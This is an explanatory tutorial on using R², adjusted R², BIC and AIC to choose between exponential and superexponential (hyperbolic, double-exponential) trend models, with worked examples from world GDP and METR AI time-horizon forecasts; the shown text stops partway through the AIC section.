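# Choosing Between Exponential and Superexponential Trends with BIC and R²

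## Trend curves, parameters and errors

A trend model is a formula for how a quantity, such as the world's population or the computing power used to train an AI model, changes over time. The formula has a few constants, called parameters, and fitting the model means choosing values for them that bring its curve close to the historical data. Forecasters usually start with exponential growth, in which the quantity grows at a constant proportional rate, like a bank balance at fixed compound interest. On a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line. In superexponential growth the proportional rate itself rises, so the line bends upward. Economists, demographers and AI forecasters often fit both kinds of curve to the same data. Two common measures for choosing between them are R², the share of the data's variation that a curve accounts for, and the Bayesian information criterion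 (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

The choice matters because curves that nearly coincide over the past can diverge enormously afterwards. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compares two forecasts of world output. In the conventional forecast, population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and output grows by 2.5% a year or less, which would roughly double it by 2047. In a superexponential model that Roodman fitted to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

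Short series raise the same difficulty. A model's time horizon, as measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a pace that would multiply it by about 380 in five years. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's figures for 15 leading models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, already in the past. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so less than one further doubling would remain. Ge and colleagues meant the curve as a warning that extrapolation is fragile, not as a forecast, and newer data give it little support.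 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four capability measures, including METR's horizon. Still, both curves closely fitted the data available at the time, so closeness of fit could not show which forecast to believe.

### The candidate curves

In the formulas below, y is the quantity, t is time and ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn proportional differences into absolute ones, so a rise of 0.01 in ln y is a rise of about 1% in y. The number of constants that the analyst estimates from the data is k. It is one more than the number of curve parameters, because the analyst also estimates the typical size of the errors.

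| Trend model | Formula | Curve parameters | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential | ln y = a + bt | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential with a change of slope at date τ | ln y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) | 4 | 5 |
| Two exponentials with a jump at date τ | ln y = a + bt before τ, c + dt after it | 5 | 6 |
| Quadratic in logs | ln y = a + bt + ct² | 3 | 4 |
| Double exponential | ln y = a + b·e^(ct) | 3 | 4 |
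| Sum of two exponentials | y = A·e^(pt) + C·e^(qt) | 4 | 5 |
| Hyperbolic | y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B) | 3 | 4 |

A break date τ counts as a parameter if the analyst chose it to suit the data, but not if something outside the data fixed it. One of the eight trends that Epoch AI fitted is a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through intermediate steps before answering) and one for the rest. A model's type determines which line applies, so there is no break date to estimate and the pair has four curve parameters instead of five.

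A formula can also contain more constants than free parameters. Kwa and colleagues write the double exponential with four constants, as a + b·exp(c·(t + d)). But b·exp(c·(t + d)) equals b·e^(cd)·e^(ct), and only the product b·e^(cd) can be estimated from the data, not b and d separately, so the curve has three free parameters.

A sum of exponentials has two parameters per term. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits four terms, and so eight parameters, to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Each term grows at its own constant rate, and the growth rate of the total rises whenever a faster term overtakes a slower one. Hanson's preferred version also has eight parameters, with three terms and two extra parameters that set how abruptly one term gives way to the next. Such a sum grows superexponentially until its growth rate settles at that of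 its fastest term.

A trend's name also depends on the scale. Epoch AI works with the logarithm of METR's horizon, so its "linear" trend is exponential growth in the horizon itself, and its "exponential" trend is double exponential growth.

### From a growth rate to a singularity date

The hyperbolic formula follows from an assumption about feedback. Suppose that the proportional growth rate of y depends on the level of y:

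growth rate of y = s·y^B

Here s scales the growth rate, and B sets how strongly that rate depends on y. With B = 1, doubling y doubles its growth rate. With B = 0.5, doubling y raises the growth rate by 41%. The usual reasoning for human populations is that more people produce more innovations, which everyone else can copy. Roodman traces the equation to a 1960 paper on world population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines the same equation for AI systems that help build better AI systems, writing the exponent as r = 1 + B.

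The proportional growth rate is dy/dt divided by y, so the assumption amounts to

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The easiest route to a solution is to follow y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows if B is above zero. By the chain rule its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. After substitution for dy/dt the powers of y cancel and leave −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) moves along a straight line from its starting value, and with y₀ for the value of y at time zero,

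y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

y = [y₀^(−B) − sBt]^(−1/B)

If s and B are both above zero, the straight line descends and reaches zero at the time

T = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

But y^(−B) can approach zero only if y grows without limit, so T is the singularity date. Writing the solution in terms of T gives the formula in the table.

In this invented example, a hyperbolic curve and an exponential with the same initial growth rate stay close at first and separate late. Let y start at 1 and grow at first by 2% a year, with B = 0.5, so that T is 100 years away. After ten years, the hyperbolic curve is at 1.23 and the exponential is at 1.22. After fifty years, they are at 4.0 and 2.7, and after ninety, at 100 and 6. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at year 100.

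On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 2^(−B), of the time the previous one took. Ord recounts an example with B = 1 from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. With a smaller B the intervals shrink more slowly, but their sum is finite for any B above zero.

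At B = 0 the growth rate is s at every level, and the solution is the exponential y = y₀·e^(st). As B falls towards zero, the hyperbolic curve approaches this exponential and T goes to infinity (with B = 0.05 in the invented case, T would be 1,000 years away). The exponential is therefore the hyperbolic model with one of its three constants fixed at zero, and statisticians call such a pair of models nested. Every estimate of B above zero implies a singularity date, even when B is too small to distinguish from zero using the data.

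Superexponential growth does not have to end in a singularity. Ord gives the example of growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. If that pattern continued, y would grow as e^(0.05t²), a quadratic in logs, which is finite at every date. A double exponential, which arises when the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of y instead of a power of y, is also finite at every date. Modest changes in theory can determine whether a model allows a singularity. Roodman notes that Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology produces double exponentials, and that Michael Kremer's 1993 adaptation of it restored the possibility of a singularity. Evidence that growth has accelerated is therefore not enough to support a singularity date, T. Such a date also does not imply that anything will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats T as a time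 before which some new influence must take over.

### Residuals, likelihood and least squares

Real observations scatter around any simple curve. A residual is an observation minus the fitted value at the same date. When the data are in logs, a residual of 0.10 means the observation lies about 10% above the curve. The residual sum of squares (RSS) is the sum of the squared residuals. Least squares is the method of choosing the parameters that minimize the RSS.

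The reason for using squared errors rather than another measure of distance comes from likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin would produce that result with a probability of about 0.001. A coin with a 0.85 chance of heads would produce it with a probability of 0.243, the highest for any value, so 0.85 is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Values from about 0.7 to 0.95 are not too unlikely either. Hanada acknowledges that no theorem requires choosing the maximum, and that doing so is a convention most people find natural.

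For a trend curve, the analyst needs an assumption about the errors. The standard one is that each observation equals the curve plus a random error from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance σ², that σ² is the same at every date, and that the errors are independent of one another. The probability density of a single residual e is then proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²). Independence allows the analyst to multiply the densities of all n observations, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the squared residuals add up to the RSS. In logarithms,

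ln L = −(n/2)·ln(2πσ²) − RSS/(2σ²)

where L is the likelihood. The curve's parameters affect L only through the RSS, which enters with a minus sign. Whatever the value of σ², the curve with the smallest RSS has the greatest likelihood. Mendez (2024), in *Fundamentals of Regression*, derives least squares in this way, and adds that the mean squared residual, RSS/n, serves as the estimate of σ². With that estimate in place, the highest attainable log-likelihood is

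max ln L = −(n/2)·[ln(2π·RSS/n) + 1]

which depends on the data only through n and the RSS. The variance σ² is the extra constant in k. The textbook chapter *Model selection* follows the same convention for a regression on several predictors: one parameter for each predictor, one for the intercept and one for the error variance.

This argument depends on each assumption. If some observations are known to be noisier than others, maximum likelihood no longer leads to the plain sum of squares. Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, show that the best estimate of a single constant is then a weighted mean, in which noisy observations count for less. If the errors are dependent, the multiplication is invalid. A constant σ² for ln y means that errors in y have a constant percentage size, not a constant absolute size.

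### Overfitting

A model with a smaller RSS is not necessarily better. When one model contains another, the larger can always match the smaller one's RSS by setting its extra parameters to the values the smaller one fixes. In practice, its RSS will be slightly lower because the extra parameters can also fit random errors in the data. This is overfitting, and it makes predictions worse because new observations will have different errors. At the extreme, a polynomial with 24 constants can pass through 24 points exactly, giving an RSS of zero, but its forecasts will be useless.

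The problem affects the choice between exponential and superexponential growth because every other model in the table except the linear one includes the exponential as a special or limiting case. The quadratic reduces to it when c = 0, the sum when C = 0 and the hyperbolic curve when B = 0. The double exponential approaches it as c shrinks towards zero while the product bc stays fixed. When fitted by least squares to the same logged data, each of these models will fit at least as closely as the exponential, even if the true process is exponential. Whether a closer fit is evidence of acceleration therefore depends on how much closer it is.

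Mendez repeatedly fits two polynomials to random portions of 60 noisy points and measures their errors on the remainder. The more complex polynomial is more prone to overfitting. Overfitting harms forecasts most, because they lie outside the range of the data. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write in their textbook chapter *Nonlinear regression* that curves made of joined cubic pieces usually fit better than straight segments but become very unreliable beyond the last observation. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter exponential already gave an R² of at least 0.96. They judged that curves with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict accurately.

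That was a reasonable judgement with 12 points, but an analyst who always keeps the simplest curve will miss real accelerations.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a series has 24 evenly spaced observations, already in logs, whose squared deviations from their mean add up to 20.00. An analyst fits three models to the series by least squares.

| Trend model | Curve parameters | k | RSS | Implied future |
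|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | Growth at the same rate |
| Hyperbolic | 3 | 4 | 0.45 | Infinity at a finite date |
| Two exponentials with a jump at an estimated date | 5 | 6 | 0.40 | Growth at the rate reached after the jump |

All three curves fit well and would be hard to tell apart on a chart. The exponential rises about twentyfold over the record, while the typical residual (the square root of RSS/n) is 0.144 for the exponential, 0.137 for the hyperbolic curve and 0.129 for the pair with a jump. The exponential was bound to have the largest RSS because it is nested in each of the other two, which are not nested in each other. We still have to decide whether the hyperbolic curve's lower RSS (0.45, against 0.50 for the exponential) justifies one more parameter, and whether the pair's RSS of 0.40 justifies three more.

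## Why R² favours flexible curves

R² compares a curve's residuals with those of a horizontal line drawn at the mean of the data. Let TSS, the total sum of squares, be the sum of the squared deviations of the observations from their mean. Then

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

R² is 1 for a curve through every point, 0 for a curve that fits as well as the horizontal line, and negative for a curve that fits worse. In the invented example, where TSS is 20.00, R² rises with the number of parameters, from 0.9750 for the exponential to 0.9775 for the hyperbolic curve and 0.9800 for the pair of exponentials with a jump.

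The larger of two nested models always fits at least as closely by least squares, so R² cannot fall when a parameter is added:

RSS(large) = minimum over all parameter values ≤ minimum over the values the small model allows = RSS(small)

R²(large) = 1 − RSS(large)/TSS ≥ 1 − RSS(small)/TSS = R²(small)

Since overfitting nearly always lowers the RSS a little, in practice R² rises with every parameter, useful or not.

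### How much R² rises by chance

Suppose that the data are pure noise, n independent Gaussian errors around a constant mean, and that an analyst regresses them on p predictors unrelated to them. The expected value of R² is then

p/(n − 1)

*Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* (Soch, 2025) proves this from the distribution of R², but there is also a geometric reason. After the mean is subtracted, the n observations can vary in n − 1 independent directions. Noise is equally likely to point in any of them, so on average each direction accounts for 1/(n − 1) of the total variation, and each useless predictor lets the fit match the data in one more direction. With 24 observations, five useless predictors produce an average R² of 5/23, or 0.22. With 23 useless predictors, R² is exactly 1, as it is for the polynomial with 24 constants.

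A teaching example from Johns Hopkins starts with a regression on age, gender and their interaction, then adds three columns of random numbers one at a time. R² rises at every step, from 0.0733 to 0.0782, then 0.0838, then 0.0847.

The same reasoning gives a benchmark for trend curves. If growth really is exponential, the residuals from a fitted exponential are noise with n − 2 directions left, because the fit has used up two. One useless extra parameter would absorb 1/22 of the RSS in the invented example, on average, and raise R² from 0.9750 to 0.9761. Three would raise it to 0.9784. The hyperbolic curve's 0.9775 and the pair's 0.9800 are both above these averages, but not by much. (The benchmark is only approximate here, since it treats singularity dates and break dates as ordinary predictors.)

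### Why growing series have a high R²

All these differences are in the third decimal place because TSS is so large. When a series grows twentyfold, most observations lie far from the mean, and any curve that rises with the data removes most of that distance. For a straight-line trend with slope b and error variance σ², Shalizi (2015), in *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, gives a formula for R² in a large sample:

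R² = b²·Var(t) / [b²·Var(t) + σ²]

where Var(t) is the variance of the observation dates. A longer record has a larger Var(t), and so a higher R², even if the errors are as big as before. The exponential in the invented example would have an R² of about 0.91 on a record half as long and 0.998 on one four times as long, with the same scatter around the curve.

A wrong curve can have almost as high an R² as the right one. Suppose a series is observed without error at many evenly spaced dates, and its growth rate climbs steadily to twice its initial value. An exponential fitted to the logs has an R² of 0.993. If the growth rate instead climbs steadily from zero, the exponential still has an R² of 0.94. Economists regard an R² above 0.9 as a good fit, according to *Parameter estimation of the Solow–Swan fundamental differential equation* (Brunner, Mayrpeter and Kühleitner, 2022). The exponential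 meets that standard in both cases, although growth accelerated throughout. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that even a trendless random walk, which drifts up or down by chance from its last value, has an R² of around 0.44 when regressed on time.

Brunner and colleagues' own fits show how little R² can reveal about the long run. They fitted two versions of a standard growth equation to US capital per worker from 1950 to 2019, one that levels off and one that never does. Both had an R² of 0.9887. The estimated ceiling in the first was about $300 billion per worker, so the data were not really enough to locate a ceiling.

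World output provides a more famous case. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fitted the curve

G = C/(t₀ − t)²

to estimates of world GDP for the years 1 to 1973. This is the hyperbolic model with B fixed at 0.5, and t₀ is the singularity date. R² was 0.9986, and the best-fitting singularity date was 23 July 2005. They also tried C/(t₀ − t), which fixes B at 1. Its R² was 0.9956 and its singularity date was 1987. For world population the ranking was reversed, and the dates were even further apart.

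| Series, 1–1973 | Curve | R² | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | C/(t₀ − t)² | 0.9986 | 2005 |
| World GDP | C/(t₀ − t) | 0.9956 | 1987 |
| World population | C/(t₀ − t) | 0.9991 | 2014 |
| World population | C/(t₀ − t)² | 0.9963 | 2065 |

Each of these curves has two free parameters, so flexibility does not explain the differences in R². A 0.003 difference in R² corresponds to singularity dates decades apart.

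Korotayev and Malkov presented the 2005 date for infinite output as the "prediction" that analysts in 1960 could have made with their data, and they recognised that the hyperbolic pattern had ended in the early 1970s. Still, the R² of 0.9986 did not indicate how soon the curve would fail. Extended to 1998, the curve gives a world GDP of $304 trillion in 1990 dollars. The estimate in Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*, from the same body of data they had fitted, is $33.7 trillion.

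The curve is also far too low for early dates. It gives about $4 billion for year 1, where Maddison has $103 billion, and $68 billion for 1500, where Maddison has $247 billion. These errors hardly affect an R² computed in dollars, because they are tiny compared with the $16 trillion of 1973. The blog Economic Logic (2012) complained that Korotayev and Malkov made too much of their high correlations, since R² will always be very high when the data and the fitted values both have a trend.

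One remedy is to remove the trend before computing R². The lecture notes *Spurious Regression* recommend this for regressions on trending data, by fitting a straight line in time and replacing TSS with the sum of squared residuals from that line. In the invented example, that sum is the exponential's RSS of 0.50. The exponential therefore scores 0 by construction, the hyperbolic curve scores 1 − 0.45/0.50 = 0.10, and the pair with a jump scores 0.20. Useless parameters would raise the score to 0.05 and 0.14 on average in the latter two cases. Detrending makes the differences visible, but the score still cannot fall when a parameter is added.

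### Adjusted R²

Adjusted R² is meant to correct for the number of parameters. Dufour (1983), in *Coefficients of determination*, traces it to the econometrician Henri Theil, who replaced the two sums of squares with unbiased estimates of the corresponding variances. With c for the number of curve parameters (one fewer than k, because the error variance does not count here),

adjusted R² = 1 − [(n − 1)/(n − c)]·(RSS/TSS)

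An extra parameter lowers RSS but also lowers n − c, so adjusted R² can rise or fall. When the data are pure noise, its expected value is zero however many predictors the model has, so the adjustment removes the average gain from useless parameters. But individual gains vary around that average, and an analyst who picks the highest score will tend to pick a model that fit the noise well by chance.

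How often luck is enough depends on the new parameter's t-statistic, which is its estimated value divided by the standard error of the estimate. Let m be n − c for the larger model. Adjusted R² rises if RSS divided by its degrees of freedom falls, that is, if

RSS(large)/m < RSS(small)/(m + 1)

Rearranging gives

[RSS(small) − RSS(large)] / [RSS(large)/m] > 1

and in a linear regression the left-hand side is the square of the t-statistic. So adjusted R² rises whenever t is above 1 or below −1. A useless parameter passes that test about a third of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2, which a useless parameter passes about one time in twenty.

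In the Johns Hopkins example, adding the first two columns of random numbers raised adjusted R² from 0.0601 to 0.0607 and then to 0.0619. Adding the third column lowered it to 0.0583.

The test for adding several parameters at once is similar, but it uses the average reduction in RSS per parameter. Adding three useless predictors together to an exponential fitted to 24 observations would raise adjusted R² about 41% of the time.

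| Trend model | Curve parameters | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 0.9750 | 0.9739 |
| Hyperbolic | 3 | 0.9775 | 0.9754 |
| Two exponentials with a jump at an estimated date | 5 | 0.9800 | 0.9758 |

In the invented example, the pair with a jump, the most flexible of the three, ranks best on both measures. Yet the evidence against the exponential is weak. The hyperbolic curve's extra parameter has a t-statistic of about 1.5. If growth were exponential, roughly one series in seven would give a t-statistic at least that large, in either direction, by chance.

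### A simulation with a known answer

The true curve behind historical data is unknown, so it is hard to tell how often a criterion picks the wrong one. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, avoided this problem by simulating data from a known curve. They took a three-parameter S-shaped curve from a biochemical measurement, evaluated it at 26 points, and added independent Gaussian errors of six sizes, with standard deviations from 0.1% to 4% of the data's range. They generated 2,000 data sets for each error size and fitted nine S-shaped curves with three to five parameters, including the true one, to every data set.

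They then recorded which curve scored best on each criterion. The criteria included adjusted R², BIC and AICc, a small-sample version of Akaike's information criterion (AIC) that also penalizes parameters. The table shows how often each criterion picked the true curve.

| Standard deviation of errors, as a share of the data's range | Adjusted R² | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.2% | 43.4% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
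| About 1% | 47.9% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| About 4% | 34.9% | 49.1% | 49.5% |

At the smallest of these error sizes, whenever adjusted R² was highest for a wrong curve, that curve had four or five parameters. Spiess and Neumeyer left plain R² and plain AIC out of this comparison. Plain R² would have done far worse than adjusted R², because the true curve is a special case of two of the larger candidates, so its R² could at best have equalled theirs. Plain AIC penalizes parameters less than AICc does, so it would probably have been lowest for the true curve somewhat less often.

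The adjusted R² scores were also hard to tell apart. At the 0.2% error size, the true curve averaged 0.99998, and a rival with the same number of parameters averaged 0.99958. The gap in AICc between them was 78 points, which on the usual conversion favours the true curve by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Even with the largest errors, all nine curves had an average adjusted R² above 0.99.

The study is stronger evidence against adjusted R² than for BIC. None of the nine candidates had fewer parameters than the true curve, so a criterion could not do worse by favouring simple curves too strongly. If the true curve had had five parameters, a heavy penalty for extra parameters might have been a disadvantage. The errors were also independent and of constant size, which is rare in historical data.

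### The "share of variation" in nonlinear fits

People usually read R² as the share of the data's variation that a model accounts for. That reading depends on splitting each observation's deviation from the mean into two parts, the fitted value minus the mean and the residual. Squaring and adding up gives

TSS = Σ(fitted − mean)² + RSS + 2·Σ(fitted − mean)·residual

The variation divides into an explained and an unexplained part only if the last term is zero. This is always true in a linear regression with an intercept, because least squares makes the residuals add up to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every predictor, and the fitted values are a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant.

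The split fails even for a straight line if the line is fitted without an intercept. Software often calculates R² for such fits by measuring variation from zero instead of from the mean. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives an example of a regression through the origin whose R² is 0.962 by the software's formula and 0.126 by the ordinary one.

Nonlinear curves generally have the same problem. Least squares still finds parameter values where no small change reduces the RSS, but the residuals need not sum to zero or be uncorrelated with the fitted values. Korotayev and Malkov's GDP curve, for instance, has no additive constant to shift it up or down until the residuals sum to zero. When the last term is not zero, 1 − RSS/TSS differs from the "explained" share, Σ(fitted − mean)²/TSS. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, the guide to the statistical software package kvr2, reports that a power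 curve fitted to six points scores 0.978 on the first formula and 1.098 on the second, although a share cannot exceed 1.

Some nonlinear trend models escape. In logs, the hyperbolic curve is

ln y = constant − (1/B)·ln(T − t)

For any given T, this is a straight line in ln(T − t) with an intercept, so the last term is zero at the best fit. The same is true of the double exponential in logs and of two exponentials with a jump. R² can therefore be read as the share of variance explained for all three models in the invented example, but not for the GDP curve fitted in dollars, nor in general for a sum of exponentials.

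R² still favours flexible curves when the nested models are nonlinear, because the proof that R² cannot fall when parameters are added uses only the RSS.

### What R² is good for

R² can still describe a single fit if the analyst states the formula and the scale. In the invented example, it is true and reasonably informative to say that the exponential accounts for 97.5% of the variation in ln y. Shalizi, who tells students of never having found a situation where R² helped, would reject even this use. Shalizi also points out that when two models share the same data and scale, one might as well compare their mean squared residuals.

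The typical residual is often more useful to a reader as well. In the invented example it is 0.144 for the exponential, so the observations usually lie within about 15% of the curve. A reader could not learn this from the R² of 0.9750. Kwa and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.96 for METR's time horizons, which fairly describes how closely 12 models followed an exponential. It is not evidence against acceleration, because an exponential can have an R² of 0.993 on a series whose growth rate has doubled.

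## How BIC charges for a parameter, and how AIC differs

Maximised likelihood has the same defect as R²: among nested models, it always ranks the largest at least as high as the rest. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, concluded that it cannot be the right basis for choosing, say, the degree of a polynomial, and proposed what statisticians now call BIC:

BIC = −2·ln L̂ + k·ln n

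BIC is −2 ln L̂ + k ln n, where L̂ is the model's maximised likelihood, k is its number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better. A closer fit reduces the first term, and each parameter adds ln n to the second. The ln n penalty comes from judging each model by its average likelihood over all possible parameter values, instead of by its maximum likelihood.

### Averaging the likelihood

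An average needs weights. Bayesian statistics takes them from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value seemed before the analyst saw the data. The average likelihood is

p(data | model) = ∫ L(θ)·π(θ) dθ

where θ stands for the parameters and π(θ) for their prior density. The ratio of two models' average likelihoods is the Bayes factor. By Bayes' theorem,

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

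so if two models seemed equally probable at first, the Bayes factor gives the odds between them once the data are in.

Hanada's coin can show how averaging penalises flexibility. One model is a fair coin, and the other allows any chance of heads from 0 to 1, with all values equally plausible beforehand. If 12 of 20 tosses land heads, the probability of that result is 0.120 under the fair coin. The flexible model can reach 0.180, with a 0.6 chance of heads. But its average over all chances of heads is only 0.048, or 1 in 21, because it makes every number of heads from 0 to 20 equally likely in advance. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.5 in favour of the fair coin. With 17 heads, the fair coin's probability drops to 0.001 while the flexible model's average stays at 0.048, so the Bayes factor is 44 in favour of the flexible model.

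A hyperbolic trend resembles the flexible coin. Its prior spreads probability over many values of B and many singularity dates, and most of the resulting curves fit the historical data badly. Those curves take up prior probability but add almost nothing to the average likelihood. The exponential's prior also puts some probability on growth rates that the data rule out, but it is spread over one fewer parameter.

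### From the average to k ln n

The integral is usually hard to calculate exactly. With many observations it has a simple approximation, which is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter.

The log-likelihood of independent observations is a sum of n terms, so its peak gets sharper as n grows. Close to the peak it is nearly a parabola:

ln L(θ) ≈ ln L̂ − (n·i/2)·(θ − θ̂)²

Here θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and i is the information in one observation, which is how much a typical observation curves the log-likelihood around its peak. There is no linear term in (θ − θ̂) because the slope at a maximum is zero.

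The likelihood itself is then a bell curve of height L̂ and standard deviation 1/√(n·i). If n is large, this curve is so narrow that the prior density hardly changes across it and can be treated as the constant π(θ̂). The area under a bell curve is its height times its standard deviation times √(2π), so

p(data | model) ≈ L̂·π(θ̂)·√(2π/(n·i))

This is Laplace's approximation. Each further parameter brings another factor of 1/√n. With k parameters, the logarithm is

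ln p(data | model) ≈ ln L̂ − (k/2)·ln n + [ln π(θ̂) + (k/2)·ln 2π − ½·ln |I|]

where |I| is the determinant of the k-by-k matrix that replaces i. The first term grows roughly in proportion to n and the second in proportion to ln n, but nothing in the square brackets grows. Schwarz kept the two growing terms and dropped the rest. Multiplying what remains by −2 gives BIC.

Schwarz's proof bounds the log-likelihood near its peak above and below by parabolas and shows that the rest of the parameter space contributes negligibly. The result holds for a wide range of priors, which is why BIC contains no prior. The main conditions are that every candidate model has nonzero prior probability and that the prior density is bounded and does not vanish near the peak.

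The original proof covers only linear models with independent, identically distributed observations, and few historical series meet those conditions. Kass and Raftery (1995) report in *Bayes Factors* that a later proof covers a broader family of models. They add that the approximation seems to hold much more widely, although they knew of no general theorem. The approximation can fail when the model's parameters include a break date or singularity date. When errors are serially correlated, n is no longer simply the number of data points.

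### The prior that BIC implies

The dropped terms do not shrink as the series gets longer. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, calls the approximation somewhat crude for this reason, but notes that the retained terms grow without limit, so they eventually determine the outcome. With a couple of dozen observations, the dropped terms can still affect it.

They cancel for one particular prior. Suppose that the prior for a single parameter is a bell curve centred on θ̂ with standard deviation 1/√i, so that it carries as much information as one typical observation. Its height at the centre is √(i/2π). Substituting this for π(θ̂) gives

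p(data | model) ≈ L̂·√(i/2π)·√(2π/(n·i)) = L̂/√n

and −2 times the logarithm of this is −2·ln L̂ + ln n, which is BIC for one parameter.

Statisticians call this a unit-information prior, and it gives ln n an intuitive meaning. Before the data are seen, the parameter's plausible range is about 1/√i wide. Afterwards it is about 1/√(n·i) wide. The range narrows to about 1/√n of its original width, and the average likelihood shrinks by the same factor. With 24 observations, that factor is about a fifth, so one more parameter has to multiply the maximised likelihood by √24, or about 4.9, to leave BIC unchanged.

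Centring the prior on θ̂ is awkward because θ̂ comes from the data. For nested models, Raftery also considers a prior centred on the extra parameter's value in the simpler model (zero, for the hyperbolic B). The approximation is no longer exact with this prior, but its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Laplace's approximation also needs enough data. Kass and Raftery's rough feeling is that fewer than five observations per parameter is worrying and more than twenty is enough for most familiar problems. The invented example has 24 observations, which gives eight per parameter for the exponential, six for the hyperbolic curve and only four for the pair of exponentials with a jump. An exponential fitted to Kwa and colleagues' 12 frontier models also has only four observations per parameter.

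### From a BIC difference to a Bayes factor

Since BIC approximates −2 times the log of the average likelihood, the difference between two models' BICs approximates twice the log of their Bayes factor:

Bayes factor ≈ exp(BIC difference / 2)

The models do not have to be nested. Harold Jeffreys, who developed this approach to testing theories from 1935 onwards, gave verbal labels to Bayes factors of different sizes. Kass and Raftery's version of the scale requires 20 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Raftery's probabilities in the table assume that the two models were equally probable before the data were considered.

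| BIC difference | Bayes factor | Probability of the better model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 50–75% | "Not worth more than a bare mention" |
| 2 to 6 | 3 to 20 | 75–95% | Positive |
| 6 to 10 | 20 to 150 | 95–99% | Strong |
| Over 10 | Over 150 | Over 99% | Very strong |

The verbal labels for strength of evidence are conventions. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that courts should not convict anyone on forensic evidence alone unless the odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1. A government planning for a possible singularity might reasonably act on much lower odds.

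### BIC for least-squares fits

With independent Gaussian errors of constant variance, −2·ln L̂ equals n·ln(RSS/n) plus n·(ln 2π + 1). The second part is the same for every model fitted to the same observations and cancels from any comparison, so analysts usually write

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Raftery gives an equivalent formula for regressions, n·ln(1 − R²) plus ln n for each predictor. Readers can therefore calculate the BIC difference between two published curves from their R² values, n and the numbers of parameters, if both R² values describe the same data on the same scale. A small difference in R² can mean a large difference in BIC. Korotayev and Malkov's two curves for world GDP differed by only 0.003 in R², but the second left about three times as much squared error as the first. If the errors were independent and of constant size, ten observations would give a BIC difference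 of 11.

The Gaussian form leads to a simple break-even rule. One more parameter adds ln n to BIC and lowers the other term by n·ln[RSS(small)/RSS(large)]. BIC therefore falls only if

ln[RSS(small)/RSS(large)] > (ln n)/n

or equivalently

RSS(large)/RSS(small) < n^(−1/n)

The extra parameter lowers BIC only if it reduces the RSS by more than the fraction 1 − n^(−1/n). Raftery shows that lowering BIC by more than D requires a fractional reduction greater than 1 − exp[−(D + ln n)/n].

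| Observations | Cut in RSS to break even | For positive evidence (D = 2) | For strong evidence (D = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| 24 | 12% | 19% | 32% |
| 54 | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| 300 | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The third row uses the same number of observations as Hanson's series for world output. The required cut in RSS falls as n grows, even though the penalty of ln n rises, because a given percentage cut lowers BIC in proportion to n. A short series can provide strong evidence of acceleration only if the acceleration is large compared with the scatter. For strong evidence with 14 observations, the extra parameter would have to remove almost half of the squared error that the exponential leaves.

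BIC's penalty is proportional to the number of extra parameters. With 24 observations, a model with three more parameters has a lower BIC only if it cuts the RSS by more than 1 − 24^(−3/24), or 33%.

BIC penalizes a model for its parameters, but not for the search that led to it. Raftery repeated an experiment by the statistician David Freedman, generating 100 observations of noise and 50 columns of unrelated random numbers as possible predictors. Stepwise regression, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their significance, selected four of the columns, with an R² of 0.18. The R² formula gives this model a BIC about 1.4 lower than that of a model with no predictors. An analyst who tries dozens of trend formulas and reports the BIC of the best one has the same problem.

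### AIC and AICc

AIC, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a few years before BIC, looks almost the same:

AIC = −2·ln L̂ + 2k

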